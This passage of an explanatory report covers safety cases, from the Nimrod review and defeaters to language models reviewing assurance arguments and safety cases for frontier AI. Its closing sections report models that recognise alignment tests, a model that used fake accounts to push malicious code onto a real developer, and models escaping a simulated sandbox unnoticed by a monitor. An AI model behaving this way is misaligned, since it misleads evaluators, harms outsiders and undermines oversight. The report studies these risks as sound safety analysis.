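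Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. He found, for example, that they were too long (a complaint that nuclear operators also make), that outside consultants wrote them, and that auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to write its own short safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

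In a 2013 speech, Judiciary UK's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD reviewed and rejected the new name, "risk case", and the Military Aviation Authority still uses "safety case". His list had more influence outside the armed forces, and ONR reproduced it in an appendix to a guide for nuclear inspectors.

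### Confirmation bias

One of the twelve shortcomings was that safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson applied this objection to safety cases in general. Because of confirmation bias, people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest, so an engineer told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety. Leveson would rather tell the engineer to look for ways the system could hurt somebody.

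The instruction could change how an engineer tests the infusion pump's alarm. An engineer asked to show that nurses hear the alarm might measure its volume in a quiet test room, while one asked to find out how a nurse could miss it is more likely to visit the ward at its noisiest.

Supporters of safety cases reply that good practice already requires engineers to analyse the hazards first, and then write an argument about what they found. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York advised Haddon-Cave that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), had warned in 2008 that a safety-case regime also needs people skilled enough to challenge an argument, and that companies and regulators often overlook this.

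The bias affects every kind of approval. A manufacturer filling in a compliance checklist also wants a favourable answer. A written argument at least gives critics specific steps to attack, but that does not show that writing it reduces the bias. In the Nimrod case, three organisations had a chance to challenge the argument and none did. Haddon-Cave adds that diagrams can make the problem worse, because a large GSN chart starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe, and its complexity gives false comfort.

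### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim could be false or the argument for it might fail. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have made searching for defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their revised method for writing assurance cases. The writer of a case records each defeater in it, along with the reason for rejecting it, the change that dealt with it, or a decision to accept the remaining doubt. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

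In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of defeater in the current GSN standard. A rebutting defeater is an argument against the claim, and an undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the argument for it.

The pump's safety case claims that a nurse who hears the alarm arrives within four minutes, and the evidence is a timed drill. A reviewer proposes an undercutting defeater, that the nurses may have hurried because they knew the drill was taking place. To resolve it, the hospital checks the pump's log for ordinary days and nights. All the daytime responses took less than four minutes, but 12 of 100 at night took longer. The claim is therefore false at night, although the drill results were accurate.

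The hospital gives the night nurse a pager that repeats the alarm. The next 300 night-time alarms are all answered in less than four minutes, which supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 responses are late. The reviewer then asks what happens if the pager's battery runs out. The hospital adds a battery check at the start of each shift and records that it accepts the remaining risk.

A critic can always think of another defeater, so somebody has to decide when to stop and which ones deserve an answer. A writer can also raise weak objections and refute them to make the case look rigorous. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, so a reviewer can check whether the writer dismissed a serious one too easily.

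It is also unclear how much the search for defeaters adds to ordinary hazard analysis. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman note that some published defeaters are just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should find anyway. The nurses' drill better shows what the method can add, because the problem was in the evidence, not the pump. But finding a problem is only useful if somebody acts on it. The Nimrod's engineers missed the route by which fuel could overflow into the compartment, but they did list the fire hazard. They left the hazard unresolved, and their customer then misclassified it.

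### Studies of real safety cases

William Greenwell and colleagues (2006) found faulty reasoning in all three of the real safety arguments they examined, including one for reducing the vertical distance between airliners over Europe. They used the results to compile a list of common fallacies, such as circular reasoning and leaving out important evidence. Three arguments are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and a bad argument does not prove that the system is dangerous. But these were finished documents, so whatever checks the organisations carried out had not removed the faults.

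NASA commissioned David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill to find out whether assurance cases work. For their 2017 report, they surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits, including better organised information and a clearer division of responsibility, and set out the evidence for and against each. Much of the support came from the experience of practitioners, who know the method well. But many of them have built careers on it, and they seldom see how the same project would have gone without it.

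Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, say in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) that better research would first have to establish what people need from a safety case. Researchers would then have to explain how writing one is supposed to meet those needs, including what the intermediate steps look like when the process goes well or badly, before measuring the results.

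Researchers could measure an intermediate step, whether reviewers find the flaws in an argument, but few controlled experiments have done so. In a small related study, two safety experts rated 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They gave each defeater separate scores from 0 to 2 for how well it identified the flaw, its location and why it mattered.

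Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from chance alone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
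|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For the bottom-left figure, the two experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters. Given how often each expert used each score, they would have agreed on about 43 by chance. Two people are a tiny sample, and they were rating short objections rather than deciding whether to approve a system. But if experts disagree this much about whether an objection is well explained, the outcome of a review may depend heavily on who carries it out.

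### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

One test is whether accidents become rarer after an industry adopts safety cases. For North Sea oil, Zotov cites an estimate by the consultancy Det Norske Veritas that the savings from avoided accidents were more than twice the total cost. The estimate compares the number of actual accidents with the number expected from past experience, so the savings also include the effects of every other improvement over the same period, such as better equipment and more careful managers.

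Timing also makes the effect of safety cases hard to measure. Industries usually adopt them after a disaster, and the years after an unusually bad year would probably be better even if nobody changed anything. If the baseline for the North Sea includes Piper Alpha, almost any later period will look like an improvement.

Major disasters are also too rare to provide good evidence of whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one every 20 years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of going 20 years without a disaster is then about 37% without safety cases and 61% with them. A disaster-free 20 years is only about 1.6 times as likely with safety cases, so it would be weak evidence that they work. Smaller accidents are easier to count, but a regime that prevents falls and burns may do little to prevent an explosion.

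Comparing industries does not settle the question either. Airliners have an excellent safety record, although their manufacturers do not usually write a single overall safety case. Leveson points to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which relies on strict requirements, verified evidence and frequent audits. The Navy started it after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and has not lost a submarine certified under it since. These examples show that an industry can be very safe without safety cases, but not whether it would be safer with them. The Military Aviation Authority argues that civil aviation can do without a single safety case because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions, while military aircraft do many different and often dangerous jobs. If that is right, the record of airliners is a poor guide to whether a new kind of AI system needs a safety case.

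### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how confident an assessor should be in a safety case. This matters because the possibility that a safety case is wrong can add more risk than the safety case estimates. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, as its safety case claims, but thinks that if the claim is wrong, the system fails once in 100. The average failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700, which is about six times the claimed rate.

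The calculation becomes harder when a claim depends on several others. The pump's top claim requires that the alarm sounds, that a nurse hears it and that she arrives in time. If an assessor is 90% confident in each of these, her confidence in all three together depends on how her doubts are related:

| Relationship between the doubts | Confidence in all three claims |
|---|---|
| All three doubts have the same cause, so the claims are true or false together | 90% |
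| The doubts are independent | 73% |
| At most one of the claims can be false | 70% |

An assessor seldom knows which row applies, so two methods can give different answers from the same opinions. Some methods use Bayesian networks, which require her to estimate how each claim affects the others. Others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets her leave part of her belief uncommitted when she has no evidence either way.

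The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the usual rule for combining opinions in Dempster-Shafer theory can give absurd results when experts disagree. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a sensor caused a fault and gives the wiring a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that the software caused it and also gives the wiring a 1% chance. Under the rule, the wiring is certainly to blame, because it is the only cause both thought possible.

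Graydon and another NASA researcher, Michael Holloway, examined 12 proposed methods in 2017. They changed the examples that the methods' inventors had published and got implausible results from all 12. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible answer, not with an experiment. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. A rough figure may still help a company see which doubt deserves more work, but an assessor should not approve a system because its score is above some threshold.

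### Language models as writers and reviewers

A long safety case is expensive to write and tiring to check. Yu and colleagues mention that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Several research groups have therefore tried using large language models for some of the work.

Translating a safety case's claims into a formal language lets software check their logic. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases in this way, then turned each result back into English for comparison with the original.

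| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

In one claim, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". The method can also miss errors. If the model turns "somebody has carried out a threat assessment" into "the threat assessment is adequate", and then translates that faithfully back into English, the two translations are consistent. A reader would notice the added judgement only by comparing the result with the original claim.

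Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters in a report on a project called Hardens. Both found general problems, such as faulty software tools and incomplete requirements. They missed the defeater he considered most important, but identified the broader class it belonged to.

Bloomfield used the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defeaters and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so she probably found about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 30. His lists of about 40 defeaters gave an estimated total of about 70. He called this speculative. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may overlook the same things, and the true total could be higher.

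Other researchers have tested whether a model can reproduce defeaters that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of which compared the output with human work. In one, a model found more than half of the human-written defeaters for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in these studies were small and had been published before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating text from their training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that no study had yet shown that the models work on full safety arguments.

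Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published assurance cases, collecting 960 reviews. Some reviews were useful. For example, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that a drug pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevented overdoses. But all four models sometimes produced false details, such as parts of an argument that did not exist. The models also scored the cases from 1 to 5. Agreement between their scores, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, which is about what chance would predict.

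These results are limited because one of the researchers rated all the reviews. There was also no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so nobody could calculate how many the models had missed. Rohlinger and colleagues instead trained a smaller program to judge defeaters, and it achieved an average F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 0.84 out of 1. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, so it learned to imitate the experts where they agreed, not necessarily to recognise serious safety problems.

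These experiments used language models from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But greater accuracy would not remove Bloomfield's main worry, which is that engineers would lose some of the understanding of a system that they gain by struggling to write its safety case. If a model writes a persuasive case in an afternoon, the company may learn as little from it as the RAF learned from the Nimrod safety case. It seems safer to have engineers write the case and a model criticise it, provided that the engineers still look for problems themselves.

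Companies could measure how well such a critic works by planting known flaws in a real safety case. If they planted 50 and the model found 40, its detection rate for flaws of that kind would be 80%. They could also count its false alarms. Giving the same documents to human assessors would show whether people do better.

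## Can a safety case be made for a general-purpose model?

A hospital that wants to use a large language model to write up consultations has to show that the notes will not harm its patients. Before releasing the same model, its developer has to answer the much broader question of whether anybody could use it to cause a disaster, or whether it might cause one on its own. Both organisations may call their answers safety cases, but the developer can assess the risk of disaster very well without producing any of the evidence that the hospital needs.

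### One model, two claims

Suppose the developer asks 50 biologists to spend a month trying to get useful help with a weapon from the model, and they fail. That is a reason to release it, but the hospital still wouldn't know how often the model writes "no allergy to penicillin" about a patient who has one. Likewise, a million accurate notes would not show that criminals can't use the model to write malware. A safeguard against misuse can even create a clinical hazard, since a model trained to avoid discussing lethal doses might leave an overdose out of the notes.

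The hospital also depends on more than the model. A note-writing product includes speech recognition, standing instructions to the model, a template, and software that files each note in the right record. So even if the developer tested its model on writing notes, it would be testing a different system from the hospital's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point about AI agents, made in October 2026 by Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face. She said that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

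British rules for these products depend on the task. A tool that only writes up consultations for a clinician to review is not a medical device, though England still requires the manufacturer and the hospital each to produce a safety case. If the manufacturer added a feature that suggested diagnoses, the product would probably become a medical device, even if the model stayed the same. Neither the device rules nor the two safety cases establish whether the model is safe to release to the public.

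The hospital's claim is narrow enough to test. The hospital can play recordings of real consultations through the whole product and have clinicians check the resulting notes. By the same arithmetic as for the infusion pump, 3,000 notes without a dangerous error would support a claim that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000 for that version at that hospital. The developer cannot draw a similar sample, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

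### Four arguments for releasing a model

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a structure for the developer's argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The developer first defines the outcomes it must prevent. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer then uses one or more of four arguments:

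| Argument | The developer's claim | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried | Users get more out of the model than the testers did |
| Control | The model might be able to, but monitors and restrictions would stop it | The model evades the monitors |
| Trustworthiness | The model could, but it behaves as people intend | The model behaves well only when it suspects a test |
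| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The adviser is wrong, or has the same faults as the model |

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to check, because testers only have to try to make the model do something dangerous, but it stops working as models improve. The control argument resembles Adelard's advice to nuclear operators to put a separate safeguard around a model. The developer has a harder job than the operator, because a capable model might try to get past its monitor, while a leak detector only makes mistakes.

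*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete safety case for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The safety case consists of the scope in which it holds, the objectives, the arguments and the evidence. The developer writes it, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide about release. Reviewers assume that the model is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise.

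In their worked sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. ONR uses the same probability as its objective for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more. Nobody could confirm by observation that a model's risk is below this threshold, since that would take about 30 million years without such an event. Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on an inability argument, in which experts choose "red lines", dangerous capabilities that the model must not have, and testers check that it has none.

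The weak step in the argument is going from the red lines to a probability. Suppose a developer thinks that, if its inability argument is wrong, the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 a year. To put the risk below 1 in 10 million a year, the developer has to be more than 99.99% sure that the argument is right (0.0001 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million). Expert judgement about a new technology seldom deserves that much confidence. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a safety case like their sketch would be sufficient, even for near-future models.

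The sketch also includes a margin for improvement after release, which covers a year of progress in prompting and surrounding software, and some further training. Once a model exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. This precaution is sensible because users often find abilities that a model's testers missed.

### What AI companies have published

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the developer followed it. Manufacturers that set their own risk limits under ISO 14971 must likewise explain why meeting those limits keeps the risk acceptable.

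Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a safety case for more dangerous future models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have published templates for an inability argument about cyberattacks and for a control argument. Developers also publish system cards, which report test results for each new model. Feakins and colleagues treat these as implicit evidence of risk reduction, but readers have to work out how the results support a claim of safety.

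Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a safety case, because they argue for conclusions about how much risk its models pose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one part of the August 2026 report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and so disputed a step that matters for later models. METR had a private version of the report and other confidential data that ordinary readers can't see.

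### Does the safety case start too late?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that developers and AI safety researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. They object mainly to the timing. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design. Safety cases for frontier AI are mostly made at release, and a model is treated as safe because its developer "cannot find issues with the system". An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

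A developer that argues safety only at release can test whether the finished model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but by then it is too late to change the training data. If it analyses the hazard from the start, it first asks whether it can keep dangerous material out of that data. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds filters, and records who accepted the remaining risk. It also records side effects. For example, training a model on people's approval can make it sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

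Feakins and colleagues also think the list of hazards is too short. A developer that counts only catastrophes as hazards may leave out a fault in the model's goals until it could kill thousands of people, and will never include flattery that worsens a user's mental illness. Hospitals most need to know about these smaller harms.

The earlier papers partly answer this question. Clymer and colleagues said developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example but mentioned that some industries write the safety case before building the system. Feakins and colleagues consider such remarks too brief, which seems fair, since neither paper works through a hazard analysis from the start of training.

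A stronger reply is that AI developers know less in advance than engine designers. An engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade before it is made, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues emphasise. An early hazard analysis would therefore involve more guesswork, but it would still be useful, because a developer can predict that a model trained on virology papers may learn some virology.

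Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has the opposite worry. He thinks writing safety cases makes developers reason worse and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development.

Their method has trouble with the worst outcomes. They note that if a developer treats human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest applying ALARP, under which a developer could release the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer must first put a finite value on extinction.

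### How York's BIG argument links a model to its setting

Habli and colleagues call their proposal the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They distinguish "upstream" safety work, on a model's capabilities in general, from "downstream" work on a particular use, and combine the two in one structure of linked arguments. For the hospital's note-writing tool, it might look like this:

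| Part of the argument | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits and risks are fairly shared, for example if the tool saves doctors time but makes more mistakes with some patients' accents |
| System | The whole product is safe on the ward, including the doctor's check of each note |
| Purpose-specific model | The model, as adapted for writing notes, meets requirements that come from the clinical hazards |
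| General-purpose model | The underlying model has no unacceptable capabilities, or controls keep them in check |

Because the parts are linked, a hazard on the ward affects how the model is developed. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians had made one in only 3%. The researchers added a penalty for large changes during training, and the model's figure fell to 8%. Testing average performance alone might never have led to this correction.

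A hospital that rents a general-purpose model cannot change its original training. The product's manufacturer may be able to fine-tune the model or make it consult approved documents before it answers, but would have to justify those measures in the purpose-specific part of the safety case.

For general-purpose AI, Habli and colleagues present Clymer's four arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. For each dangerous capability, the developer must argue either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The developer must also define terms such as "unacceptable outcome" and "credible AI advisor", so an assessor can dispute the definitions.

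Habli and colleagues accept that some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as hiding a capability during tests. Here the developer's evidence does matter to the hospital, because if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the hospital's own tests may also give misleading results. The BIG argument shows where such evidence belongs but does not supply it, and Habli and colleagues say case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed.

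### Models that recognise tests

AISI tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

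A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in service. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test cases without misbehaving. If the cases represent real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below 0.3%. But if the model considered in 960 of them that it might be in a test, and this could have affected its behaviour, the developer can rely only on the other 40. With 40 cases, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. Some of those 40 may also be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

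The 96% figure does not prove that the model behaves worse in real use. A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or suspect a test and behave as it would otherwise. It may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, so the tests could still be representative. The developer can find out only by measuring how the suspicion affects behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A safety case would need to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but the post complains that Anthropic gave little or no such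 estimate.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

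Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation deserves less weight, because the model might behave well only for the test. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

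AISI's results also affect control arguments, which depend on monitors. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially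 when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

The hospital has an easier task than AISI because it can play recordings of real consultations through the finished product. The model then receives the same kind of input as in service and has few signs that it is being tested. A developer cannot test a model with real attacks on power stations in the same way.

### Assessors inside AI companies

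In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to an employee's, including company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

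In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's judgement of it.

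Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident examiners in banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism of its authority is the most serious, because bank examiners have legal powers and ONR can shut down a plant, while METR can only publish what it finds. Even so, its staff see more than an outsider could learn from a published report. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

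Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.
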